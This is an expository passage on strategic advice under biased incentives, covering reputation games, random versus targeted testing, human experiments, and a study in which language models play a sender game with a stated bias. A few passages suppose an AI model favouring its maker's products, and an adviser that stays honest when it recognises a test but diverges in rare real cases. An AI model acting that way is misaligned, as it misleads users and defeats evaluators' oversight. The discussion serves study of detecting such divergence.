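An anchor can also harm both sides when their interests are nearly aligned. Bertomeu considers analysts who give a label, such as "buy", and then a price target tied to a private model. If the analyst's upward bias is small and does not shrink as the state rises, both sides prefer the label alone, under some further conditions. Each label already covers such a narrow range of states that the target adds little information. But the target makes the higher label more attractive to an analyst on the boundary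 between two labels, so the labels must cover wider ranges to keep analysts honest. This widening does slightly more harm than the target does good. In Bertomeu's numerical illustration, the extra loss is about 1% of the total.

The ranking can reverse at larger biases. When the bias is half a standard deviation of the state, Bertomeu's example has only two labels, and adding the number benefits both sides.

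### What the receiver must know about the bias

Unlike cheap talk, full delegation does not require the receiver to know b(θ), because there is no message to interpret. The receiver still needs some limit on the bias to judge whether delegation is worthwhile. For example, if they know only that the bias never exceeds 0.2 in either direction, they can be sure that the loss will not exceed 0.04.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a receiver who also has no idea how likely each state is and wants to minimise the loss in the worst state. Without randomness, the receiver chooses between full delegation, whose worst loss is the square of the largest possible bias, and a fixed action of 0.5, whose worst loss is 0.25. The best random rule always allows one low default action, bans the actions just above it, and sometimes also offers a higher range with random limits.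 The receiver needs to know only that the bias is upward and how large it could be. This rule cuts the worst loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 when the maximum bias is 0.5, but only from 0.04 to 0.039 when the maximum is 0.2.

More precise tailoring requires knowing the whole bias function. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) solve the same worst-case problem for a bias that may change direction once. With an outward bias, the sender gets their preferred action near the agreement state and faces lotteries further out. With an inward bias, the receiver must randomise even in the agreement state. Otherwise, senders in more extreme states would claim to be in that state, as they would in cheap talk.

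Such tailoring can leave the receiver worse off if they are wrong about the bias. The ban on actions between 0.86 and 0.94 works only if the sender wants slightly more than 0.9 in rare cases. If the sender wants 0.89 instead, they choose 0.86 every time, and the loss is 0.00091, about twice the loss without the ban.

The exact payment schedule also depends on b(θ), but any bonus between 1 and 5 works for the inspector, so the receiver needs only a rough idea of the inspector's motives. To limit what a sender learns, the receiver must know which cases cause the conflict and roughly how strong it is on average. In Bertomeu's normal case, the bias doesn't affect how much uncertainty a report removes, but the receiver must still know the size of the bias to subtract the right amount of inflation.

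## What a good record on ordinary questions shows

A receiver who does not know an adviser's bias can try to infer it from past reports, but this is difficult when the bias appears only in rare cases, as with a bridge inspector who always reports "safe" and is nearly always right. How much a good record proves depends on how an adviser with bad motives would have reported in the same cases.

### How much a correct report proves

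Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the adviser is a friend, who always tells the truth, and a 10 per cent chance that the adviser is an enemy, who wants the receiver to decide wrongly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds that the adviser is a friend by the following ratio after each correct report:

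(chance that a friend reports correctly) / (chance that an enemy reports correctly)

The odds that the adviser is not an enemy start at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If an enemy would have lied half the time, each correct report doubles the odds, and five raise them to 288 to 1, or 99.7 per cent. If an enemy would have lied one time in ten, five correct reports raise the probability only to 93.8 per cent. If an enemy would have told the truth every time, the probability stays at 90 per cent however many correct reports the adviser gives.

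The receiver sees the same reports in all three cases, so the record alone cannot show which calculation is right. The receiver also needs some idea of when an enemy would lie.

### When an enemy cashes in

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a receiver who must repeatedly decide whether to trust a sender with unknown motives. The sender can show reliability only through actions, so even an enemy may give accurate and valuable information for a while, then exploit the trust this has earned. Because some decisions matter more than others, the enemy has to choose when to exploit that trust.

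*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020) uses a version of Sobel's game with simple payoffs. In each round the state θ is 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the receiver chooses an action *a* between 0 and 1. The receiver's loss is x(a − θ)², where x is the importance of the decision, and the enemy's payoff equals that loss. The receiver learns the true state after acting, and since a friend never lies, a single lie exposes the enemy.

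Let d be the probability that the receiver gives to the current report being a lie. The receiver's best action is then a distance d from the reported state. For example, if d is 0.1 and the sender reports 1, the receiver chooses 0.9. The enemy gets xd² by telling the truth and x(1 − d)² by lying, so lying brings an immediate gain of x(1 − 2d). After a lie, the receiver ignores all further reports and chooses ½, which gives the enemy x/4 from each later decision. The enemy lies now if

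x(1 − 2d) > T − E,

where T is what the enemy expects to get from later decisions if the receiver still trusts them, and E is what they expect if the receiver has stopped listening. The left side is the current gain, and the right side is the value of continued trust.

Suppose a receiver who starts out 90 per cent sure that the sender is a friend faces five ordinary decisions with an importance of 1, then one with an importance of 5. If enemies always tell the truth about ordinary decisions, the receiver fully believes those reports, so an enemy would gain 1 by lying in the first round. The enemy would then get 0.25 from each of the other four ordinary decisions and 1.25 from the important one, so E is 2.25. An enemy who waits gets nothing from the ordinary decisions and 5 × 0.9², or 4.05, from lying about the important one. Continued trust is therefore worth 4.05 − 2.25, or 1.8, which is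 more than the gain of 1, so the enemy tells the truth.

The value of trust rises to 2.8 by the fifth decision, because fewer ordinary decisions remain to be spoiled after exposure. The five correct reports have left the receiver's belief at exactly 90 per cent. The sixth round is the last, so the enemy no longer needs the receiver's trust afterwards and lies. An enemy behaves this way whenever the last decision is at least about 3.6 times as important as an ordinary one.

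The receiver still benefits from listening. Their expected loss over all six decisions is 0.45, compared with 2.5 if they ignored every report, because even an enemy gives five honest reports first. But those five reports are not new evidence about the sixth.

A good record is more informative when the receiver starts out suspicious. In Ettinger and Jehiel's main case, only 20 per cent of senders are friends, and the fifth decision is five times as important as the others. If every enemy waited until the fifth decision to lie, the receiver would believe the early reports and distrust the fifth, so an enemy would do better to lie early. Ettinger and Jehiel calculate that only about 14 per cent of enemies wait in equilibrium. The share rises to 18 per cent if the key decision is ten times as important as the others, and falls to 7.5 per cent if only 10 per cent of senders are friends.

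In their main case, the condition above implies that the chance of a lie, given none so far, falls from about 39 per cent in the first round to 31, 20 and 8 per cent in the next three, then jumps to 35 per cent for the key decision. Four correct reports raise the probability that the sender is a friend from 20 to about 65 per cent, because most enemies would have lied by then. A receiver who assumed that enemies lie half the time in every round would put that probability at 80 per cent and would expect a lie to be less likely in the key decision than in any earlier round.

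Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give a political example adapted from work by David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board fills a post for each of five terms. It can choose a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it each term, or a more able one, who is worth 1 if they follow the policy the board wants and 0 if they follow the opposite. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the more able candidate shares its aims, so for a single term it would choose the safe one.

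With five terms to fill, the board appoints the able candidate for the first four. If that candidate has opposite aims, they follow the board's policy for the first three terms to keep the post, follow it with a probability of one half in the fourth, and abandon it in the fifth. Good behaviour in the first three terms therefore leaves the board's belief that the able candidate shares its aims at one in three. Good behaviour in the fourth term raises that belief to one half, because this is the first term in which a candidate with opposite aims might have behaved differently. The able candidate and the safe one are then worth the same to the board, so it picks between them at random for the fifth term. If the able candidate broke with the board's policy in the fourth term, the board picks the safe one.

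### Honest mistakes and suspicious truths

In these games the sender always knows the truth, so a lie ends the enemy's reputation. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose information is sometimes wrong, such as company insiders and market gurus. The public cannot easily tell a false announcement from an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out.

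For example, suppose the sender's information is right 90 per cent of the time. A friend is then wrong in 10 per cent of reports, and an enemy who reverses one report in ten is wrong in 18 per cent. If the receiver starts out 90 per cent sure that the sender is a friend, a wrong report lowers that to 83 per cent and a correct one raises it to just under 91 per cent. The enemy can make up for one lie with about six correct reports.

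In both models the friend simply tells the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) examines whether a friend who cares about being believed later would tell the truth. In one of its examples, a financial adviser tells an investor whether to buy a risky asset. A good adviser has the same interests as the investor, while a bad one always wants the investor to buy more, perhaps to get rid of surplus stock. The adviser's information is useful but sometimes wrong, and the investor later sees how the asset performed.

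Suppose the adviser is good with a probability of 90 per cent and has information that is right three times in four. If a good adviser reports honestly and a bad one always says "buy", Morris's formulas give the following reputations after one report:

| Report | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | 87% | 69% |
| "Don't buy" | 100% | 100% |

An adviser loses some reputation by correctly recommending buying and gains some by wrongly advising against it. A good adviser who thinks the asset is worth buying must therefore choose between helping the investor now and being believed next time.

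Morris proves that the first report conveys no information if the next decision matters enough. Good advisers say "buy" less often to distinguish themselves from bad ones. The investor then becomes more suspicious of that recommendation and responds to it less, so bad advisers also stop making it. In the end, the report depends on neither the adviser's information nor their motives, so it doesn't help the investor tell good advisers from bad ones.

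Reputation can also help the investor, because it may lead a bad adviser to give less biased advice and may show who is bad before the next decision. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm done when good advisers hide what they know. If the first decision matters more to the investor than the second, good advisers can report honestly and the benefits are larger. Honesty is therefore most at risk in minor decisions that come before a major one, and an ordinary record is made up of such decisions.

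A very good reputation can protect the investor less than a middling one. In an example where the bad adviser cares ten times as much about the second decision as the first, they lie most of the time if their reputation is very low or very high, because one more report would hardly change it. They are most honest in between, where they have the most to gain from honesty.

These results depend on what the bad adviser wants and knows. Sobel's enemy wants the wrong action in both states, so no truthful report looks suspicious and a friend can safely be honest. If advisers had perfect information and cared enough about the second decision, there would be an equilibrium in which good and bad advisers both told the truth about the first decision. The investor would then get accurate advice on that decision but learn nothing about the adviser's motives.

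### The threat to stop listening

If the relationship has no fixed end, the receiver can threaten to ignore a sender who lies even once. If both are patient and the truth always comes out, this threat can in theory sustain full honesty. But carrying it out harms both of them, so after a lie both would prefer to forget it and start again. A sender who expects this has little reason to fear the threat.

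In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) work out what remains possible when the two sides can renegotiate. Their example is a minister whose only source of information is a permanent official the minister cannot fire. They require that no stage of the agreement, including the punishments, be worse for both sides than another, because both would then agree to switch to the better one.

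The main theorem is that the receiver's payoff must fall short of the ideal, in which the sender is always honest and the receiver always acts in their own best interest, by at least some minimum amount, no matter how patient the players are. A punishment must leave the receiver at least as well off as normal cooperation does, or the receiver would rather forgive. If cooperation already gives the receiver the best possible payoff, a punishment can match it only if the sender keeps reporting honestly and the receiver keeps believing the reports. But a sender can gain by lying to a receiver who keeps believing them.

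The minister can still get honest reports by compromising. The official tells the truth, and the minister chooses an action partway between their two ideals. The minister can then withdraw this concession as part of a punishment without being hurt by it. When the bias is constant, as in Crawford and Sobel's example, a more biased official leaves the minister worse off, but even with an extremely large bias the minister does better than with no information.

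The theorem requires only some positive probability of conflict, so it also covers an adviser who disagrees with the receiver once in ten thousand decisions. The size of the shortfall depends on the adviser's preferences and on how likely each state is. Kivinen and Kuzmics first assume that each side can observe the other's whole strategy after every round, but the main result also holds if both sides see only the state, the message and the action. The threat is even weaker if the receiver never discovers the truth about the rare cases, or if one of those cases is important enough to end the relationship.

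An expert's dislike of lying may help. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) considers an expert who knows how much they dislike lying, but whose audience does not know this. It builds on older results showing that if the expert's best reporting policy involves chance, repetition alone cannot give even a very patient expert the full benefit of a binding promise. The paper then works out the most that each type of patient expert can achieve with this uncertainty.

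### An adviser with no strategy

An adviser can have the same record as Sobel's enemy without any plan to build trust. An analyst may sincerely overrate companies in one industry, or an AI assistant may favour its maker's products because of how the company trained it. Such an adviser gives good reports on ordinary questions because their objective there matches the receiver's interests. Their reports change in the rare context because their objective is different there.

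An adviser with a hidden divergence would have answered the ordinary questions correctly, and so would an adviser without one. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore one, so a good record on those questions doesn't change the probability that the adviser has a hidden divergence.

A larger future benefit can keep a strategic enemy honest for longer, but neither that nor a threat to stop listening affects an adviser with no strategy. However, this adviser answers a question the same way even when it looks like a test, so testing can find the divergence if it includes questions from the rare context.

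### Random tests and targeted tests

Suppose the rare context makes up one in 10,000 queries and the tester draws n queries at random. The chance that none of them belongs to the rare context is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If a situation arises once in 10,000 tests on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that a run of 10,000 tests will not include it. It takes about 30,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. In the bridge example, one inspection in 1,000 finds danger, so about 37 per cent of runs of 1,000 inspections include no dangerous bridge. An inspector who never warns would have a perfect record in those runs.

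A query from the rare context may not reveal the adviser's bias, because the adviser may diverge in only some of these cases. The next table also gives figures for an adviser who diverges in a fifth of them.

| Random tests | Chance of seeing no divergence if it occurs in every rare case | If it occurs in one rare case in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 82% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 55% |
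| 100,000 | 0.005% | 14% |

The tester must also recognise a bad answer. A tester who misses half of the bad answers needs twice as many tests for the same chance of catching one.

A clean set of random tests is still some evidence that the adviser has no such divergence. If the receiver starts out 90 per cent sure of this, 10,000 clean tests raise the figure to about 96 per cent when the divergence occurs in every rare case, but only to about 92 per cent when it occurs in one in five. The tests also show with 95 per cent confidence that the adviser gives bad answers to fewer than about three queries in 10,000. That may be reassuring if all errors are about equally harmful. But if a bad answer in the rare context causes a loss of 1,000,000, as a collapsed bridge might, an error rate of three in 10,000 would mean an average loss of 300 per query.

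Targeted tests need far fewer queries than random ones. If an adviser diverges in one in five cases from the rare context, twenty questions from that context would all miss the divergence only 1.2 per cent of the time. The tester would need about 223,000 random queries to do as well. If the adviser passed all twenty targeted tests, the receiver's confidence would rise from 90 to 99.9 per cent.

Knowing which context to test is difficult. Suppose the tester lists fifty suspicious contexts and asks twenty questions about each, for 1,000 tests in all. If the list has a 60 per cent chance of including the right context, the tests miss the divergence about 41 per cent of the time. That is half the failure rate of 10,000 random tests, but more questions about the same fifty contexts would hardly lower it. Random tests can find a context that nobody thought to list, as long as it occurs in the queries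 the tester draws from. Neither method is likely to find a context that has never arisen and that nobody has imagined.

With a strategic enemy, targeted tests work only if the enemy cannot tell them from real decisions. An enemy who recognises a test gains nothing by lying and so answers honestly. Suppose the tests are well disguised, a successful lie about a real decision is worth 4 to the enemy, and continued trust is worth 2.8. If a share r of the important-looking cases are tests, a lie gains the enemy 4(1 − r) on average and always loses the 2.8 from continued trust, so lying is worthwhile only when r is below 30 per cent. More frequent tests keep the enemy honest but do not reveal who the enemy is. To catch an enemy, the tester must make tests rare enough that lying still seems worthwhile, and accept that some lies will be about real decisions.

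## Evidence from human advisers

Economists have tested the advice game on people since the 1990s, mostly with students playing for small sums in a laboratory. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they know the bias exactly. Studies of working analysts, estate agents and doctors involve much higher stakes, but researchers have to infer the bias from the adviser's position.

### Games with a constant bias

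Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, ran the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's predictions. The experiment had four states and four actions, and a sender could name one state or a run of neighbouring ones. As preferences diverged, messages became less informative and actions matched the state less often. The decline in matching was weak between adjacent levels of bias but much stronger between levels further apart. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in the survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, note that no equilibrium fits how people behaved at the higher biases.

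*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports a sharper test at the University of California, Los Angeles. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver could choose any whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 points for matching the state and lost points at an increasing rate as the error grew. The sender's ideal action was the state plus a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. No two players met more than once, so reputation had no effect.

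The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means the message or action follows the state perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't follow the state at all. Full honesty is an equilibrium at the smallest bias because neighbouring states are two apart, so claiming the next state up would lead to a higher action than the sender wants.

| Bias | Best equilibrium | State and message, predicted / actual | State and action, predicted / actual | Receiver's points, predicted / actual |
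|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | full candour | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | {1, 3} or {5, 7, 9} | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | {1} or {3, 5, 7, 9} | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | babbling | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

Advice became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But at the three larger biases, senders revealed more than any equilibrium allows, which economists call overcommunication.

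At a bias of 4, receivers averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they would have averaged by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium. The messages contained useful information, but receivers took them too literally. For example, when a sender with this bias reported 5, the true state averaged 3.25. Based on Cai and Wang's frequencies, a receiver would have earned about 80 points by responding with 3 and about 70 by responding with 5.

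Practice did not correct this overcommunication. Cai and Wang had one group play 31 rounds at the largest bias and found no clear trend towards equilibrium. *Cheap Talk Games* reports similar overcommunication among Taiwanese players, although a simpler version with three states produced results closer to the theory's predictions.

People also don't seem to divide the states into cells. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* concludes from 25 years of experiments that senders add an amount to the true state. A receiver who knew the amount could subtract it and recover the state, so these reports can be more informative than reports that only name a cell. In theory the pattern is unstable, because senders would exaggerate more and more.

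Cai and Wang explain the results by how many steps ahead people think. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender one step ahead adds the bias, and a receiver who expects this subtracts it. At a bias of 4, a sender another step ahead always reports 9, which was by far the most common message. Cai and Wang could match about 75 per cent of their players to a type like these.

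A dislike of lying is another possible explanation. In Kartik (2008), *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, bigger lies reduce the sender's payoff more. Senders in low states inflate their reports but still reveal the truth, while those in high states pool at the top of the scale. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found that this model fitted their data best in an experiment where senders could also spend money to make their messages more credible. But Kartik's receivers know that reports are inflated and adjust for it, so a dislike of lying alone can't explain receivers who would have done better to ignore the advice.

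### Conflict in only some states

Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, point out that most of this research keeps the conflict the same in every state. A few experiments vary it from state to state.

Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *Do Liars Believe?*, tested a game much like the example of the bridge inspector who always wants the bridge left open. The receiver has $10 to keep or invest. Investing it returns $18 in the good state and nothing in the bad one, and the two states are equally likely. The sender knows the state and gets $13 if the receiver invests, so their interests agree only in the good state. In theory, the sender's report is worthless, and a receiver who cares only about average earnings keeps the $10, because investing blindly returns $9 on average.

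Sixty students chose what they would do in each role. In the bad state, 36 would have claimed that the state was good and 24 would have told the truth. After a favourable report, 40 would have invested. Investing was the right choice on average, because at these rates a favourable report is true 62 per cent of the time, which makes the investment worth about $11.20.

Some people give a warning even when the theory predicts that nobody will. Sheremeta and Shields attribute this partly to concern for the other player and partly to a dislike of lying. However, senders stood to gain only $13 by lying, and an inspector whose livelihood depended on keeping bridges open might lie more often. Players' trust also did not simply reflect their own honesty. As receivers, 26 of the 60 responded to a favourable report in a way that would have been a mistake if the sender had behaved as they did when they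 were senders.

Honest messages can remain credible over many rounds even when some senders imitate them to mislead. In 2001, Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle published a three-state game in which the sender wants the receiver to recognise the first state but to mistake the second for the first. No equilibrium reveals the second state. Blume, Lai and Lim report that senders in the second state often imitated those in the first, but not often enough to destroy the credibility of messages sent in the first state. In the last five of forty rounds, senders in the first state always got the action they wanted.

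In another experiment in the survey, by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, a leader knew whether the return on a joint project was low, intermediate or high, and benefited if a follower couldn't tell intermediate from high. When leaders could send only precise messages, they often claimed "high" in the intermediate state. When they could also be vague, they used vague messages in exactly that state. A vague message therefore indicated that the return was intermediate, but followers failed to infer this.

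Cabrales and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on conflicts of interest that arise only in some situations. In their game, the sender, the receiver and an object are each randomly assigned black or white, and a player is interested in the object if its colour matches their own. An interested sender wants the receiver to bid low, while an uninterested sender earns the same whatever the receiver does. The receiver wants to bid high only if the object matches their own colour, but doesn't know the colour of the object or the sender. They therefore conflict only when both are interested in the object, and only the sender can tell when that is the case.

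In the most informative equilibrium, the sender lies about the colour in the case of conflict and tells the truth in the other three cases, but the 204 participants in Siena, Italy, did not follow this pattern.

| Situation | True reports in that equilibrium | Actual true reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both interested (conflict) | 0% | 36% |
| Only the sender interested (interests agree) | 100% | 83% |
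| Only the receiver interested (sender indifferent) | 100% | 64% |
| Neither interested (sender indifferent) | 100% | 68% |

Senders were more honest than predicted in the case of conflict and less honest in every other case. The extra dishonesty had the larger effect on receivers. In equilibrium, a report that the object is the receiver's colour is always true, because no sender gains by making it falsely. The frequencies in the experiment imply that such reports were true only about 67 per cent of the time. Receivers averaged 83 points, compared with 80 under babbling and 105 in the informative equilibrium, so they got only about 14 per cent of the possible gain from advice.

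Cabrales and colleagues attribute much of the pointless lying to envy. An uninterested sender gets 20 points, while a well-informed receiver can get as many as 160. In a separate task, about 58 per cent of participants preferred two euros each to two for themselves and four for someone else. Deception was significantly less common in a comparison game without a conflict of interest, so a conflict in some situations seems to have made people less honest in others. The result resembles the spillover in Dilmé's theory, but the cause differs because Dilmé's senders don't care what the receiver earns.

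None of these games tests the prediction that reports are vaguest about extreme states when the bias is outward and about middling states when it is inward. No published experiment appears to have compared the two biases. Overcommunication might weaken the effect. If senders reported the action they wanted, a receiver who knew the bias function could work out the exact state under either bias.

### When disagreement is the exception

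*Habitual communication* (Ioannidis, 2024) studied what happens when players used to one level of conflict occasionally meet another. This resembles the case of an adviser who usually agrees with the receiver, except that both players can see the bias in every round.

The experiment had 256 participants and five states. Half played thirty rounds with a bias of about 0.2, small enough for full candour, and half with a bias of about 2, large enough to rule out any informative equilibrium. All then faced a bias of about 1, either in all of the next thirty rounds or in ten of them, scattered among rounds with the bias they already knew. The table gives the correlation between state and action at the new bias. In the most informative equilibrium, this correlation would be 0.65.

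| Earlier experience | New bias is rare: first five rounds / next five | New bias is constant: first five rounds / next five |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.56 |
| Conflict | 0.51 / 0.40 | 0.66 / 0.64 |

Past experience had a large and lasting effect when the new bias was rare. When the new bias was constant, people adapted, and their past experience had no significant effect. Each condition had eight independent groups, which is enough to show the gap between groups with different past experience but leaves the individual figures uncertain.

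Receivers' habit of trusting may be stronger than senders' habit of being honest. Ioannidis counted how many players stuck to one strategy in the first thirty rounds and kept it when the bias changed. Among players who were used to agreement and rarely met the new bias, 25 of the 32 receivers did this, compared with 11 of the 32 senders. Some never noticed the change, while others noticed it and decided to carry on as before.

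A high correlation doesn't prove that the receivers were safe, because a steady exaggeration barely lowers it. Suppose every sender overstated the state by one, up to the maximum of 5, and every receiver believed it. The correlation would still be 0.97. At a bias of 1, this would not harm receivers, who would average 94 points under Ioannidis's payoffs, compared with about 91 in the best equilibrium. But if the bias were 2 and senders overstated by two, a trusting receiver would average about 74 points, compared with 81 for one who ignored the advice. The experiment did not include a rare bias of that size after a history of agreement, so it does not show whether people would keep trusting advice when doing so lowered their payoffs.

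### Professional advisers with and without a conflict

Researchers can compare advisers of the same kind who have different incentives, even though they can't set a working professional's bias. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) compared "buy" recommendations for companies that had recently gone public. Some came from the underwriter, the bank that had handled the share sale, and others from unaffiliated brokers. The underwriters' picks performed worse before the recommendation, when it came out and afterwards.

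The last of these results suggests that investors did not discount the advice enough. If they had, the share price would already have reflected the bias, and there would have been no reason for it to lag later. Michaely and Womack conclude that the market did not recognise the full extent of the bias, even though an underwriter's identity is public. Investors may therefore fail to use the context even when they can see it.

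*Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) compared large and small trades on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts' recommendations. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", and they discounted underwriters' recommendations even more heavily. Small traders followed recommendations literally. The theory's receiver, who knows the bias and corrects for it, resembles the large traders much more than the small ones.

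The comparison can't show why underwriters' analysts were too favourable. They may have been trying to please a client, or the company may have chosen a bank whose analysts already admired it. The analyst would be sincere in the second case, but an investor who followed the advice would lose just as much. Analysts in the comparison group have conflicts too. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, point out that analysts also face pressure to please potential clients, and that banks earn fees from mergers and other services as well as from share sales. If these conflicts make the comparison group too favourable, the gap between the two groups understates the bias.

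*Conflict or Credibility* argues that the conflicted analysts' praise was a credible signal of good inside information, which a company could not easily publish itself because it was legally liable for statements made when selling shares. Some of the praise may have signaled such information, but the poor performance of underwriters' picks makes it hard to believe that most of it did.

Estate agents sell their own homes as well as their clients', so their advice can be compared with their own choices. When selling a client's home, agents receive only a small share of any increase in the sale price but bear much of the cost of waiting for a better offer, so they have a reason to recommend a quick sale. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), Levitt and Syverson found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more than comparable homes and stayed on the market 9.5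 days longer. The gap was wider where agents had a greater advantage in information, as one would expect if clients were relying on advice they could not check. But agents may also own homes that are better in ways the data don't record, or be more patient sellers.

*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) instead varies the receiver's knowledge, by comparing mothers who were doctors with similar mothers who were not. The doctors were almost 10 per cent less likely to have a caesarean section, which often pays the obstetrician more than a vaginal birth. Johnson and Rehavi attribute about a quarter of this gap to differences in where and by whom the two groups were treated. They also compared California hospitals with different financial incentives. The incentives had a large effect on the treatment of other mothers but very little on that of doctors, who could judge for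 themselves whether they needed the operation. This makes selection a less likely explanation for the rest of the gap.

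## Language models given a stated bias

A researcher can give a language model a bias by stating its payoff in the prompt. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did this in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), using the textbook version of Crawford and Sobel's game.

In each call, a model played the sender. The prompt gave it the state, both players' payoff formulas and its bias, which was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. The model then had to send one short message with no explanation. Four of the eight models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B.

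The prompt had five versions. One was neutral, one asked the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed accurate and honest communication. The other two gave the number of cells in an equilibrium, one correctly and one overstating it by two. The experiment used the same 200 random states throughout and took 39,569 calls.

The receiver was a statistical program, not a language model. It estimated the state from each message after training on other messages from the same model, bias and prompt, each paired with its true state. It could therefore learn exactly how each sender exaggerated, which a real principal may not be able to do.

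### The state plus the bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the states into twenty equal ranges and measured how well the receiver's estimate identified the right one. A score of 0 means the messages convey nothing, and 1 means they always identify the range. Across the eight models, the score fell from 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 to 0.82 at a bias of 0.12. The best equilibrium would give scores of 0.53 and 0.18 at those biases, so the models conveyed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as equilibrium allows. As the bias grew, information fell only a little more than half as fast as in theory.

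The table shows the results for the four models without extended reasoning. The last column gives the straight line that best fits their numerical reports.

| Bias | Information, equilibrium / models | Receiver's loss, equilibrium / models | Typical report in state θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0 / 0.0004 | θ |
| 0.01 | 0.53 / 0.94 | 0.0033 / 0.0017 | 0.007 + 0.999θ |
| 0.04 | 0.33 / 0.89 | 0.0132 / 0.0010 | 0.035 + 0.994θ |
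| 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.83 | 0.0263 / 0.0035 | 0.077 + 0.968θ |
| 0.12 | 0.18 / 0.78 | 0.0352 / 0.0103 | 0.130 + 0.904θ |

The models announced roughly the state plus their bias instead of dividing the states into cells. Human senders similarly add an amount to the truth. At the largest bias the line is less steep, perhaps partly because reports could not sensibly go above 1. A sender who always added 0.12 but stopped at 1 would produce a line of about 0.133 + 0.96θ.

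These reports are informative but not honest. If the receiver takes them at face value, the sender gets the action they want and the receiver's loss is b², as under full delegation. With a bias of 0.12, that loss is 0.0144, less than half the loss in the best equilibrium. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it from the report and lose almost nothing.

Asking for honesty instead of payoff maximisation made little difference to the information score. The payoff prompt scored 0.037 higher by one method of reading the messages, and the honesty prompt scored 0.022 higher by another. This score can't show whether the honesty prompt reduced the exaggeration, because adding the same amount to every report leaves the information unchanged. The fitted lines, which combine the neutral, payoff and honesty prompts, are better evidence. If the models had told the plain truth under the honesty prompt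 and added the bias under the other two, the average offset would have been about two-thirds of the bias. At the largest bias, the actual offset was slightly more than the bias itself.

Some models understood the game better than others. When asked which action each player would like best, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly 15 times out of 15 and Llama once. Hasani Balyani and colleagues suggest that Llama may have just repeated the state. But each of the four models had an average offset of at least 0.05 across the positive biases, and repeating the state would have produced no offset.

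### Telling the models how many cells to use

The reasoning models could often work out the equilibrium when the prompt stated the right number of cells. With a bias of 0.04, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct cell in 99 per cent of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 80 per cent, Kimi-K3 in 45 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 per cent. None of the other four models exceeded 0.5 per cent at any bias.

Giving the models a false number of cells tested whether they were reproducing a memorised division. When GPT-5.5 was given a count of six cells instead of four, 2 per cent of its messages named a cell from the true equilibrium. The rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 99 to 14 per cent, though it was still 35 per cent at a bias of 0.08. The models were therefore mostly using the number in the prompt.

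Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can play the equilibrium but don't unless prompted, which they call a failure of propensity, not competence. The word "failure" is debatable, because vagueness hurts the sender too, and the hint lowered the reasoning models' payoffs at a bias of 0.01.

### Two measurement errors

The main finding depends on a correction to the program that estimated the state from each message. The faulty version first converted the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The type of embedding used did not preserve the value of a number such as "0.0592". About 98 per cent of the messages from the first four models contained a number, so the program lost most of what they conveyed. It gave an average information score of 0.30 for the positive biases, just below the equilibrium average of 0.32, which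 made the models appear to hide nearly everything.

The problem showed up in a check at zero bias, where the models had no reason to exaggerate. The embeddings accounted for only 53 per cent of the variation in the state, and the researchers had set 80 per cent as the threshold for failure. The corrected program reads the number in a message if there is one and uses embeddings only if there isn't. It accounts for 99 per cent of the variation at zero bias and raises the average score at positive biases to 0.86. Simply taking each stated number as the receiver's action gives 0.70, so the models still convey far more information than equilibrium allows.

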